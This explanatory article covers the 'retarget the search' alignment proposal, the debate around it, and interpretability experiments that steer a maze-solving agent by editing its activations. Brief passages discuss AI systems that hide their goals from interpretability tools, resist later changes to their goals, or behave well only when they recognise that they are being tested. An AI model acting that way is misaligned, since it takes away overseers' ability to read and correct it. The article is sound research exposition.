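# Retargeting the search in trained neural networks: why internal edits often fail and what maze-solving agents show

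## Background: the maze task, the trained network and the ways of editing it

Retargeting an AI agent means changing what it steers towards by editing the numbers inside it, without changing its input or its training. One proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, is to retarget advanced systems by finding the part of a trained network that represents its goal and putting a different goal there. Some of the earliest direct evidence on whether real networks can be edited this way comes from a fairly small network that moves a cartoon mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. In 2023, researchers found that they could often send the mouse somewhere else by editing the network.

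### What a trained network computes

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, here the colour values of the pixels in an image, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. For example, inputs 3 and 4 with weights 2 and −1 give 2×3 − 1×4 = 2. Between layers, the network applies another rule, often replacing every negative number with zero (a ReLU). Without such a rule, all the layers could be replaced by a single layer. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the numbers the network computes along the way are called activations.

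Training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same for every input image. Activations exist only during a forward pass and depend on the image.

Networks that process images mostly use convolutional layers. In such a layer, a small square of weights slides across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. The results form a grid with the same layout as the image, so the number at the top left of the grid depends on the pixels around the top left of the image. A layer has many of these squares of weights, and each produces its own grid, called a channel. If one square gives large sums on yellow blobs, its channel is a rough map of where the yellow blobs are.

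A policy is a function that gives the probability of each action in a situation. The maze agent's policy is its network, which takes an image of the maze and outputs probabilities for five actions: up, down, left, right and doing nothing. The program samples an action from those probabilities, the mouse moves or bumps into a wall, and the network receives the next image.

Reinforcement learning sets the network's weights. The network starts out acting more or less at random and receives a numerical reward when something good happens. The training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make actions with better results more probable. Any goal the network ends up with is a by-product of millions of these adjustments, since nobody programs it to find the cheese.

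### The mazes and the fifteen agents

The maze agents come from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). They adapted a game from Procgen, a suite of simple arcade-like games with algorithmically generated levels. In the original game, the cheese is placed at random anywhere in the maze. Langosco and colleagues first fixed it in the top-right corner, then trained further agents with the cheese somewhere in increasingly large regions around that corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the insides of these trained networks. They count fifteen networks, one for each n from 1 to 15, where network n was trained with the cheese on a random free square within the top-right n×n squares of the maze. They focus mainly on the n = 5 network, which they chose because it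 behaves oddly in new mazes, because it is too large to understand at a glance, and because anyone can see what a mouse in a maze is doing.

Every maze sits on a 25×25 grid, and smaller mazes are padded with solid wall. The mazes contain no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left. The only reward is 10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. Training discounts rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so reaching cheese after 100 steps is worth 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.05. For a policy that maximised this quantity, the only distance to the cheese that would matter is the number of steps along the corridors, but the trained agent does not quite behave that way.

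Each agent trained on 100,000 different mazes for 200 million time steps, using a standard algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization. Langosco and colleagues say a run takes roughly 30 hours on a single graphics processor. The n = 5 network has 3.5 million parameters (mostly weights) and 15 convolutional layers. Its input is a 64×64 colour image of the entire maze, or 12,288 numbers. No activations carry over from one time step to the next, so each forward pass depends only on the current image.

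*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and more informal write-up of the same project, reports that the network has fifteen raw outputs. It has this many because Langosco and colleagues used one design for all their games. Two of the five maze actions have three outputs each, two have one each, and the fifth has the remaining seven. The probability of each action is the sum of the probabilities of its outputs.

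### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent in a new situation can fail by losing its skill, so that it gets stuck or wanders about, or by competently pursuing a goal other than the one training was meant to instil. Langosco and colleagues study the second kind of failure, goal misgeneralisation. They consider it potentially more dangerous because an incompetent agent mostly causes accidents, while a competent one can use its abilities to reach bad outcomes.

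They also give a formal definition. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what the agent did. One can explain τ as the work of something that pursues a goal R, or as the work of a mechanical rule d that has no goal, and average over all the candidates of each sort:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d),

where η is the weight that each candidate gets in advance. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and yet, on average over its trajectories, p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ). In a small grid world where the sums are computable, Langosco and colleagues simulated a policy that always walks to the place where the goal used to be. It came out as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, the same figure as for a policy that finds the real goal. A policy that knew a single route and moved at random elsewhere got 0.07. For anything much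 bigger the calculation is intractable, as they concede, so in the mazes the verdict rests on watching where the mouse goes.

During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to that corner. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the agent walked competently past it to the top right. The reward was not faulty, but reaching the cheese and reaching the corner earned the same reward in every training maze, and reaching the corner was apparently easier to learn.

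More varied training helps, though how much depends on the game. In CoinRun, a Procgen platform game with a coin that normally lies at the right-hand end of the level, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved how well agents generalized. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and found that training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to handle coins anywhere. The mazes required more variety. Performance rose as the cheese region grew, but the agents kept using location as a stand-in for cheese until the region was quite large.

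The n = 5 agent falls in between. In some mazes it goes to the cheese, in others it ignores the cheese and goes to the top-right corner, and occasionally it ends up at neither. To look for a pattern, Mini and colleagues ran it in mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. After they excluded mazes with the cheese inside the old 5×5 region, 5,239 runs remained. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the decision square, the number of steps between them, and the distance from the cheese to the top-right square. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger.

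Mini and colleagues read this as a network with several goals whose influence depends on context. They are most interested in the straight-line distance, because an agent that simply maximised discounted reward would have no use for it. But dropping that term from the model lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, whereas dropping the cheese's distance from the corner lowers it by six and a half. When they fitted the same model to the networks with other training regions, the straight-line term had zero weight for n = 3, 11 and 12 and the opposite sign for n = 14, while the other two terms kept their sign throughout. It therefore seems safe to say that cheese near the corner and cheese a short walk away attract the mouse more, but the evidence that visual closeness as such does so is weaker.

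Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found that picking training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score made misgeneralisation rarer than standard random selection did, including in a cheese-in-the-corner maze. The method did not prevent misgeneralisation in every case. It applies during training, whereas editing starts from a trained agent with whatever goals it has picked up.

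### The layer where the edits go

The maze network has three blocks of the same design, called IMPALA blocks. Each begins with a convolution and a pooling step, which shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. Two residual blocks follow, each with two convolutions. A residual block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so information from earlier layers can pass through largely intact. Each IMPALA block therefore has five convolutions, for a total of fifteen. After the third IMPALA block, the network flattens its grids into one long list, and two ordinary layers turn the list into the fifteen outputs.

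Mini and colleagues make their edits at the end of the first residual block inside the second IMPALA block. This is about halfway through the network, with eight convolutions before it and seven after. Here the network's whole internal state is 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768 numbers.

Each of the 256 grid positions corresponds to a region of the image, but not to exactly one maze square. The maze has 25 squares in each direction and the grid has 16 positions, so each position spans about a square and a half. The layer is a promising place to intervene because it is still local. A convolution passes information only between neighbouring positions, and the layers that combine the entire image come at the very end of the network. Turner and colleagues point out that cheese in the top-left corner of the image can have influenced only a limited patch of each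 channel by this stage. A channel can therefore still serve as a map, and a researcher can hope to change one part of it without changing the rest.

### The kinds of edit

Suppose a layer has two channels, each with two positions, left and right. For some maze, channel A holds (0, 3) and channel B holds (1, 2).

Clamping means fixing chosen activations at a set value during the forward pass. For example, clamping the left position of channel A at 5 changes A to (5, 3). The later layers then run as usual on the altered values. A real maze might never produce a channel with high values in both positions, which is one reason to doubt that the later layers will respond to it sensibly.

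Zeroing is clamping at zero, usually for an entire channel. For example, zeroing channel B changes it from (1, 2) to (0, 0). Researchers use zeroing mainly as a test. If the mouse behaves differently without channel B, the later layers were using that channel.

Resampling replaces activations with those recorded on another input. For example, if channel A is (0, 3) on one maze and (4, 0) on a second, we can run the network on the first maze with A set to (4, 0) and channel B left at (1, 2). This tests what information a channel carries. If channel A depends only on where the cheese is, copying it from a maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place should change nothing, while copying it from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should change the behaviour. The network also produces the copied values on a real input, though perhaps not in combination with the other channel's values.

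A steering vector is the difference between activations on two inputs. With cheese in the maze the four activations are (0, 3, 1, 2), and with the cheese removed they are, say, (0, 1, 1, 2). The steering vector v is the first list minus the second, (0, 2, 0, 0). On a later forward pass with activations a, the edit replaces a with a + αv, where α is a number the researcher chooses. If a is (1, 2, 0, 3), then α = −1 gives (1, 0, 0, 3) and α = +1 gives (1, 4, 0, 3). Subtracting v on the original input with cheese would just restore the activations without cheese. The edit is more interesting when the mouse is at another square or in another maze, where subtracting v no longer simply restores the activations without cheese.

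All of these edits last for only one forward pass. Since the agent has no memory, an edit has to be repeated at every step to keep its effect, and the agent returns to its original behavior as soon as the edits stop.

Changing weights, by contrast, alters every later forward pass. Turner and colleagues describe task arithmetic as the counterpart of their own edits. It calculates how further training on a new task changed the weights, then adds that difference to the original weights or subtracts it from them. If the extra training moved the weights 2 and −1 from the earlier example to 2.5 and −1, the difference is (0.5, 0). Subtracting it from the original weights leaves 1.5 and −1, and the sum for inputs 3 and 4 falls from 2 to 0.5. The sum also changes for every other image whose first input isn't zero.

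## The proposal to find a network's search process and change its target

More varied training is one remedy for goal misgeneralisation. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, proposed another in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), which is to find the process in the network that makes its plans and change what that process plans for. He calls this "Just Retarget the Search".

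Wentworth was reacting to a habit of proposing an elaborate alignment scheme, then adding that it would work much better with great interpretability tools (tools for working out what the numbers inside a network represent). He thinks that with tools that good, people could skip the scheme and align the system directly.

### Two assumptions and one edit

Wentworth assumes that training leaves the network with a general-purpose search, which takes a goal as input and can find plans for many different goals. He bases this on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on how training can produce a network that is an optimiser with its own goal. He also assumes that the network has an internal concept of something we would be content to have it pursue. His candidates include human values, what the user intends, imitation of a human, and corrigibility, which is roughly a willingness to accept correction.

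To argue that a network would have a usable concept of any of these targets, Wentworth appeals to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different minds trained in the same world end up with roughly the same concepts. In *The Plan* (2025), his latest yearly research update, he illustrates it with gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about how they are moving. After a short time, the only facts that still help to predict the gas are its energy, its volume and the number of molecules, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all do well to describe it with those three numbers. Human values are very different from the energy of a gas, and Wentworth himself guesses that user intention or human mimicry would be easier than human values to express in a network's concepts.

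The edit has three steps: find the concept, find the search process, and give the concept to the search as its goal. If the mouse had such a search, some activations would represent the top-right corner as the target, and the edit would replace that with the cheese's position. Researchers could often move the mouse by overwriting activations in the actual maze network, but that alone does not show that the network searches.

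Alignment researchers often distinguish outer alignment, which is choosing a good goal for the system, from inner alignment, which is getting the trained system to pursue that goal and not another one that happened to do well in training. The mouse that walks past the cheese is a failure of inner alignment. Wentworth claims that retargeting completely eliminates the inner alignment problem because the designers set the goal directly, though they still have to choose it. He considers this real progress because other proposals, in his view, tend to move the hard part from one black box to another.

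The claim depends on a lot of successful interpretability work. Researchers have to show that the activations they found set the goal, and that no other part of the network encodes a competing one. The edit may also disrupt computations elsewhere in the network that training had adapted to the old goal.

Wentworth lists several other difficulties. Designers may have to describe the target by combining the network's own concepts rather than selecting a single one. They would probably also have to retarget repeatedly during training, while the search is only partly formed, to keep a badly aimed system from emerging first. He doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He thinks it is probably acceptable for weaker systems, since most of the elaborate schemes are also meant for those.

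He offers two consolations in case either assumption fails: the elaborate schemes would probably work less well too, and a system without retargetable search might not be very dangerous. I put little weight on the claim about danger, because it holds only if dangerous capability requires general-purpose search, which is one of the main things his critics doubt.

### Why training might produce a general-purpose search

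Many readers of the proposal pictured search as generating complete plans and throwing away the bad ones, which Wentworth calls "babble and prune". They doubted that training would produce this kind of search because it is usually very inefficient. Wentworth's reply, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), defines a general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal.

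People manage this without much babbling. Someone who needs groceries notices that shops are everywhere but free time is scarce, so they first look for a gap in the calendar rather than imagining thousands of complete trips. Frozen food has to go straight home, so they look for a gap towards the end of the day, then pick a nearby shop. Each step rules out a large class of plans at once. Wentworth also mentions a man who, within a couple of years, built a prototype of an office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. He did most of these only once, so he can hardly have learned a separate set of tricks for each.

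A search can also break a problem into smaller ones. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle might consist of a route to Sacramento and a route on from there. Each part is a route-finding problem, so the same process can solve it with different endpoints, which programmers call recursion. A search that works this way has to accept many different goals, so Wentworth expects retargetable search even in a system trained on a single goal.

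Recursion also affects what the edit should change. Suppose we want the system to go to Denver instead of Seattle. If we overwrote the goal in every call, a call for the route to Las Vegas would return a route to Denver, and the system could no longer plan a trip in stages. Wentworth therefore wants to edit the goal only in the outermost call, which starts the whole process, so that the search can still set subgoals on the way to Denver. The outermost call is easy to find in a written program, but in a network a researcher would have to distinguish the activations that hold the final goal from any that hold a subgoal.

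Wentworth also argues that training favours compact solutions. In a toy network with ten parameters, each with ten possible values, a policy that needs exact values for only four parameters leaves six free, so a million settings implement it, compared with only a thousand for a policy that needs seven exact values. All else being equal, training is more likely to find the more compact policy. One general search that serves many tasks should take fewer parameters than a separate routine for every task, at least if the training tasks are varied enough.

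Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that training does not select for inner search, said that Wentworth's post moved him substantially towards expecting it, but he kept two reservations. He argued that recursion favours search only in recurrent networks, which can apply the same weights repeatedly, and the transformers behind current language models are not recurrent. He also rejected the compactness argument, because he thought training finds solutions with small weights, which need not have short descriptions. He added that if most parameters were free to vary, people should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of ten to a hundred, but performance collapses after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that small weights and short descriptions may be roughly equivalent, and that having half the parameters free would already be a lot. The point about recurrence seems harder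 to answer, and it also applies to the maze network, which is not recurrent.

Wentworth's definition also has a problem. Oliver Sourbut pointed out that it seems to include solving a least-squares problem by inverting a matrix, a fixed calculation that returns the best answer without weighing any alternatives. Because the definition concerns inputs and outputs, it gives researchers little idea of what to look for among a network's activations. *Searching for Search* (2022) goes further, arguing that we have very little idea what algorithms networks learn and that, on closer inspection, we don't even know what "search" is.

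### Changing the goal of A* on a small grid

Wentworth's critics mostly worried about heuristics, the rules or estimates that determine which options a search tries first. A small example with A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard route-finding algorithm, shows why.

A* keeps a list of squares it has reached. For each square it computes f = g + h, where g is the number of steps taken from the start and h is an estimate of the number of steps left to the goal. The algorithm repeatedly takes the square with the lowest f off the list and expands it, which means adding its neighbours to the list. It stops when it takes the goal off the list.

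For example, a search might run on a 5×5 grid with no walls, where each step goes to an adjacent square. It starts at (0,0), the bottom left, and its original goal is (4,4), the top right. Its h is the number of steps to the goal if nothing is in the way. We now want it to go to (0,4), the top left.

The algorithm uses the goal in two places, the stopping test and the estimate. If we change both, the estimate for square (x,y) becomes x + (4 − y). Each step up the left-hand edge adds one to g and subtracts one from h, so f stays at 4. A step to the right raises f to 6. The search therefore goes straight up the edge and expands five squares, including the start and the goal.

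If we change only the stopping test, the estimate is still (4 − x) + (4 − y), or 8 − x − y. Since g is x + y, f is 8 on every square of the grid:

| Square | g | h for the new goal | f | h left over from the old goal | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| (0,4) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (4,4) | 8 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 8 |

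The search's next steps depend on how the program breaks ties. If it breaks them by lowest h and then by a step to the right, it runs along the bottom row, climbs the right-hand edge to the old goal, and works back column by column, reaching (0,4) last after expanding all 25 squares. If it chose steps upwards instead of to the right, it would happen to reach (0,4) after expanding only five. With no heuristic, the search would expand at most 15 squares, the ones within four steps of the start, so a heuristic left over from the old goal can be worse than none.

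The gap widens on larger grids, reaching 100 squares versus up to 10,000 on a 100×100 grid. With walls and several possible routes, the search might also return a route that is too long, because A* guarantees the shortest one only if h never overestimates the remaining distance. The old estimate breaks that condition here, since it gives 4 at the new goal, where the remaining distance is zero.

### Whether the heuristics would follow the goal

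Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, responded in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He called retargeting an interesting baseline but preferred the elaborate schemes, partly because they still benefit from mediocre interpretability tools. In one such scheme, debate, AI systems argue in front of a judge. A debater that can show only which of its opponent's neurons are active can still warn that the opponent seems to be thinking about synthesising pathogens. Retargeting can't use such partial knowledge. Shah's other reason was that the systems we care about probably won't contain a retargetable search. Wentworth agreed that the choice between the approaches depended on these two points.

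Shah regards inner search as a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only weak arguments in its favour. He also thinks search is inefficient. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of its computation goes into generating those plans, and changing how it chooses among them may not help much. If it has generated ten routes to the top-right corner and we ask for the best route to the top left, it can only choose from those ten, which all lead to the wrong corner.

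Wentworth replied that this sounded like brute force, and pointed to A*. Shah answered that retargeting A* means changing the heuristic as well as the goal, as on the grid. The heuristics in a powerful AI would presumably be far more specialised than today's. He did not see how anyone would produce a matching heuristic, even with a perfect description of the desired goal.

In Wentworth's view, the search can produce the estimate h by a method called relaxation, which means ignoring some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier version, and using that solution as a guide to the full problem. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line, and its length can serve as h. The same method works for any goal. On the grid, counting the steps as if nothing were in the way gives 8 − x − y for the old goal and x + 4 − y for the new one. A network will recompute the estimate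 when we change the goal if it has learned this method, but not if it has learned only the 25 values for (4,4).

He added that many heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone short of time benefits from finding a free slot first, whether they are planning a meeting, a holiday or a workout. The laws of physics and limits on money and time constrain nearly every plan, so heuristics based on them should still work when the goal changes.

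Shah then asked which of two designs Wentworth had in mind. In one, the whole network is a search with a single fixed goal. Shah saw no reason why training would keep such a search general when shortcuts specific to that goal would make it faster. In the grid example, if the goal is always (4,4), the 25 stored numbers are enough. In the other design, the search is a subroutine, and another part of the system determines what it searches for. The important alignment work then concerns that other part.

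Wentworth said he meant roughly the subroutine, and that much of the choice of subgoals happens inside the search itself. Shah wondered whether the plan was to cut out whatever chooses the goals and hardwire "human values" in its place. He asked why, if that would not cripple the system, training had not already hardwired "reward" there. Wentworth answered that he would replace only the outermost goal and leave the recursive calls alone.

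They also disagreed about people. Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with full power to read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it basically possible, since people take on new jobs and tasks all the time. But he expected the retargeted person to be quite unlike a normal human, because most people act out of habit most of the time and this one would pursue a single target relentlessly.

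By the end, Shah accepted that a network could plausibly have the design Wentworth described. He saw no very strong reason for retargeting to fail in such a network, and agreed that his point about efficiency did not clearly apply to it. He still expected real systems to be much more closely tuned to their training domains, and search to play only a minor role in them. What training produces is an empirical question, and neither of them had evidence from trained networks to settle it.

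### Whether a retargeted system could compete

Mark Xu extended the point about heuristics using Stockfish, a chess engine that combines a search, which we can retarget, with heuristics that are good only for winning. Suppose we wanted it to maximise the number of pawns it ever has. (It already has the most pawns it can ever have when the game starts, but the same point applies to keeping as many pawns as possible.) Its methods for judging whether a move is likely to win would no longer help, and someone would probably have to recompute its whole table of endgame results. Xu expects that finding equally good heuristics for the new goal would take a separate learning process. Similarly, an AI with a good concept of human values would still have to learn how its actions affect those values in the long run. Until it did, it would lose to AIs that kept their specialised goals.

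He thinks the loss could be large because good heuristics tend to multiply a system's speed. He compares shuffling a list until it happens to be in order with using quicksort, an efficient sorting algorithm. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so shuffling takes millions of attempts on average, while quicksort needs a few dozen comparisons.

Wentworth basically accepted that specialised heuristics are much faster, but replied that systems that depend on them won't be artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which he expects to account for most of the catastrophic risk. Another commenter thought that people with such good tools could probably retarget all the relevant AIs, which would then pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. Xu answered that even moderate competition would make that inefficiency matter.

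Wentworth's reply gives a reason to expect that a general system would have some competence at a new goal, but it doesn't establish how much competence the system would lose in the switch. Humans are general too, as Xu noted, but they are far better at seeking status than at constructing large cubes of iron. If the loss turns out to be severe, designers who can read the search's target could restart training and guide it towards the target they want, perhaps without completing a full training run each time. That would be expensive and would no longer be retargeting in Wentworth's sense, but it would keep much of the benefit of knowing the system's target.

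### Hidden goals and blurred concepts

The proposal assumes that researchers can read the system's goal. A deceptive system might try to obscure its goal, so the tools would have to be good enough that it could not fool them. The usual reply is to run the tools almost continuously from the start of training, so that researchers can detect the goal as it forms, before the system is able to hide anything. Even supporters of this idea concede that it looks extremely expensive. Setting a good goal early might also help it last, because a system capable enough to understand its own training would resist later changes to its goal, including bad ones.

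The trouble with editing early is that the system's concepts are also immature. A network learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires, so its concept of "what the user intends" may be imprecise. Critics call this the pointer resolution problem. An analogy is an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls because he wants to know whether to eat meat. He cares about something real, but "soul" describes it poorly, and a yes or no answer will help him only until his questions get more detailed. Similarly, a network whose search aims at an imprecise concept might behave well for a while. As it learned finer distinctions, the concept could develop in several directions, some of them not what its designers meant. A precise definition from the designers would not solve this by itself, because retargeting can only use concepts that the network already has.

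One suggested remedy is to include the target in every step of training, for instance through the reward, so that training pushes the network to refine the concept as its abilities grow. The designers would then need a good specification of the target after all, and training on a poor proxy is risky. This remedy also brings back some of the inner alignment problem that retargeting was supposed to remove, since the network can again learn a goal other than the one the reward stands for.

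Some human concepts may be missing from a network rather than just blurred. Love, humour and perhaps consciousness may come naturally to humans because of how human minds work, and a differently built mind might have no reason to form those concepts. The counterargument is that a system that predicts people well has to model what they want, so a good model of people should contain their values in some fairly explicit form. That seems plausible for the wants of particular people, but it is less clear that the model would contain what people would value after much more reflection, which is closer to what some alignment researchers want a superintelligence to aim at.

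### Where the idea stands

Shah returned to the subject after OpenAI released its o-series models, which spend extra computation on reasoning before they answer. A commenter had suggested that AI companies were now embracing the inefficient kind of search that Shah had thought unlikely, and that changing the prompt or the evaluator would retarget it. Shah agreed that a new prompt or evaluator redirects such a system, as a new prompt does any chatbot, but he stood by his view. He sees a great difference between getting better results from longer thinking and having an explicit internal goal that someone can swap. He seriously doubts that the first AI systems to transform the world will have such a goal, and is unsure whether later superintelligences will. If prompts kept working all the way to superintelligence, he would conclude that alignment had never been a problem.

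Wentworth has kept the idea in his later plans. In *The Plan* (2023), researchers would clear up their basic confusions about agency and abstraction, build interpretability that generalises robustly, look through the AI's concepts for a good target and then retarget the search. The 2025 *Plan*, published on 31 December 2025, also ends with retargeting the search. He describes this as a median plan among many possible ones. He mostly researches natural abstraction, which he considers a bottleneck for nearly every plan that could work.

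The progress he reports there is on what he calls natural latents, a mathematical account of which information makes a good summary of a system. The energy of a gas is one such summary. We can estimate it from any one of many small regions, and once we know it, measuring one region adds almost nothing to what we know about a distant one. Wentworth says this work leaves open what form such summaries naturally take, and he calls the question of how a neural network represents them "much more wide open". Retargeting starts with finding the concept, so three years after the proposal he did not yet have a general method for the first step.

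Shallow Review's 2025 overview of AI safety research still includes the idea. Its entry *Natural abstractions* describes retargeting as finding components that act like a utility function, which scores outcomes, and replacing calls to them with calls to "user values".

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains why it gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team was disappointed by the progress so far, including its own, and says that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach. It now picks concrete problems in current models and tries the simplest methods first. The team does not rule out that the ambitious approach could work with more time, but its assessment makes the proposal to retarget a network's search look less promising, because that proposal assumes great interpretability tools.

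The team's favourite example is still an edit to a model's internals. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector made from a prompt about a test and a prompt about a real user, and the model then showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. Neel Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, reports that when his team already knew roughly which concept they wanted to detect or change, simple tools like this worked better than sparse autoencoders, a much more elaborate way of breaking activations into interpretable parts. The Anthropic edit changed how the model treated its situation without anyone having to find a search process or a goal.

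## Finding where the maze network represents the cheese

Mini and colleagues began by working out which features of a maze predict where the mouse goes, so they too did not start by looking for a search process. They then looked for activations that track the cheese's location. About halfway through the maze network they found eleven channels that do, and they tested whether the later layers use them.

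### Which distances predict the mouse's choice

Their predictions come from logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),  where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃.

Here p is the predicted probability that the mouse reaches the cheese. The x's are the three distances from the background section, which are the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The b's are coefficients set by the fitting procedure. For the n = 5 network, b₀ is 1.355 and the other three are −1.405, −0.577 and −0.516. When all three distances are zero on the regression's scale, p is about 79%. Raising only the distance from the cheese to the top-right square by one unit lowers z to −0.05 and p to 49%.

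The 82.4% accuracy is an average over ten random splits, each with a fifth of the mazes held out for testing. Always guessing that the mouse reaches the cheese is right 71.4% of the time, so using the distances avoids a little under two fifths of that guess's mistakes. No model could predict every outcome, because the mouse samples its moves at random and can end up in different places in the same maze.

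Mini and colleagues narrowed eleven candidates down to these three distances. They measured the distance between each of five pairs of landmarks, both in steps and in a straight line, and added the distance from the cheese to the bottom-left corner of the grid. Six of the eleven beat the 71.4% baseline on their own. The best, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right 5×5 region, reached 77.5%. All six had negative coefficients, meaning the mouse reached the cheese less often when the distance was larger.

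### Why the signs matter more than the sizes

In their earlier write-up, Mini and colleagues used a fourth distance, from the decision square to the top-right region. Its coefficient was positive, so a mouse further from that region seemed more likely to choose the cheese. This surprised them because they expected the cheese to attract the mouse most in places that resembled its training. A commenter warned that even the sign of a regression coefficient may be misleading when the measurements are correlated.

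Suppose, for example, that the walking distance to the cheese, s, is always exactly twice the straight-line distance, d. Then the formulas −0.6s, −1.2d and −1.0s + 0.8d make identical predictions in every maze. We can't tell from the data which formula is right, even though the first gives straight-line distance no influence, the second gives it a negative influence and the third a positive one.

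In the real mazes, the two distances between the decision square and the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so they usually rise and fall together, but not in every maze. The usual measure of this overlap is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one measurement's variation that the others predict. For two measurements, R² is the square of their correlation, here 0.785, which gives a factor of about 4.7. Each coefficient is then a little over twice as uncertain as it would be without the overlap. Mini and colleagues treat any factor above 4 as a warning. In a regression on all six predictive distances, the two straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner have factors of about 108.

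They therefore looked for coefficients that keep the same sign however the regression is run. The number of steps from the cheese to the top-right square fails this test, because its coefficient is negative on its own but +1.142 alongside the other five distances. When they fitted all six distances on 2,000 random splits of the data, only the coefficients of the three distances they kept had the same sign every time. They also ran regressions on 200 random subsets of the six distances and report that the three again kept their signs. (Their list of six coefficients gives +0.523 for the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese. This looks like a misprint, since the team had earlier reported −0.523 and a positive value would contradict the claim that the sign was stable.) They warn against drawing conclusions from the sizes of the coefficients, which depend on which other variables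 are in the regression.

Stable signs only describe correlations, so the researchers also edited mazes by hand. When they lengthened the walk to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances fixed, the mouse became far less likely to go for it. The effect of the cheese's distance from the corner is also visible in individual mazes. In one, the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese on its way to the corner, but in another, where the cheese is further from the corner, it doesn't make a two-square detour.

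The effect of straight-line distance to the cheese is harder to isolate by hand, and the statistics are less settled. Distance still predicted the outcome after the regression accounted for the number of steps, but in a second set of 10,000 runs it did not improve the predictions of some regressions, and the team did not know why. The uncertainty matters because this was the effect they cared about most. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, had proposed testing for it before the work began, but he later said he would not have made it a headline result.

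### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

To study the network's internals, which the regressions left out, the researchers compared its activations on the same maze with and without cheese. Peli Grietzer went through the channels where the activations differed. In the layer described earlier, which has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, he noticed that channel 55 was positive around the cheese and negative elsewhere. When he moved the cheese to the left, the positive patch also moved left.

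He then zeroed channel 55 and watched the mouse's action probabilities in dozens of mazes. The pull towards the cheese became slightly but reliably weaker, and he saw no other change. He looked through the remaining channels and found ten more that visibly follow the cheese: 7, 8, 42, 44, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. He chose them by eye, so the list could include channels that also respond to other things and miss channels where the pattern is less obvious to a person.

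The negative values probably matter less than the positive ones. The next residual block begins with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so the block's own calculations cannot use them. However, the block also passes its input, including the negative values, to the third IMPALA block. Mini and colleagues suspect the negative values are mostly noise.

Such channels are unsurprising, since the cheese is the only yellow thing in the picture. At this depth, cheese in the top-left corner of the image can affect only 25 of the 256 positions in a channel. A channel might track the cheese perfectly without influencing where the mouse goes, so the researchers needed to intervene to test for that influence.

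### Swapping in activations from another maze

Zeroing a channel shows that it matters, but not what information it carries. To find that out, the researchers use resampling. They take a maze, A, and generate a second maze, B, with different walls but the cheese at the same coordinates. They record the activations of the eleven channels on B and copy them into a forward pass on A, leaving the other 117 channels unchanged.

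They then repeat the procedure with a maze B whose cheese is in a different position. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, only this second swap should change what the mouse does.

Mini and colleagues did this in 200 mazes with the mouse at the decision square. Channels from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most probable action in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The cheese's position therefore accounts for most of these channels' effect on the decision. The 11% indicates that they also carry something else that the later layers use, though its effect is weaker.

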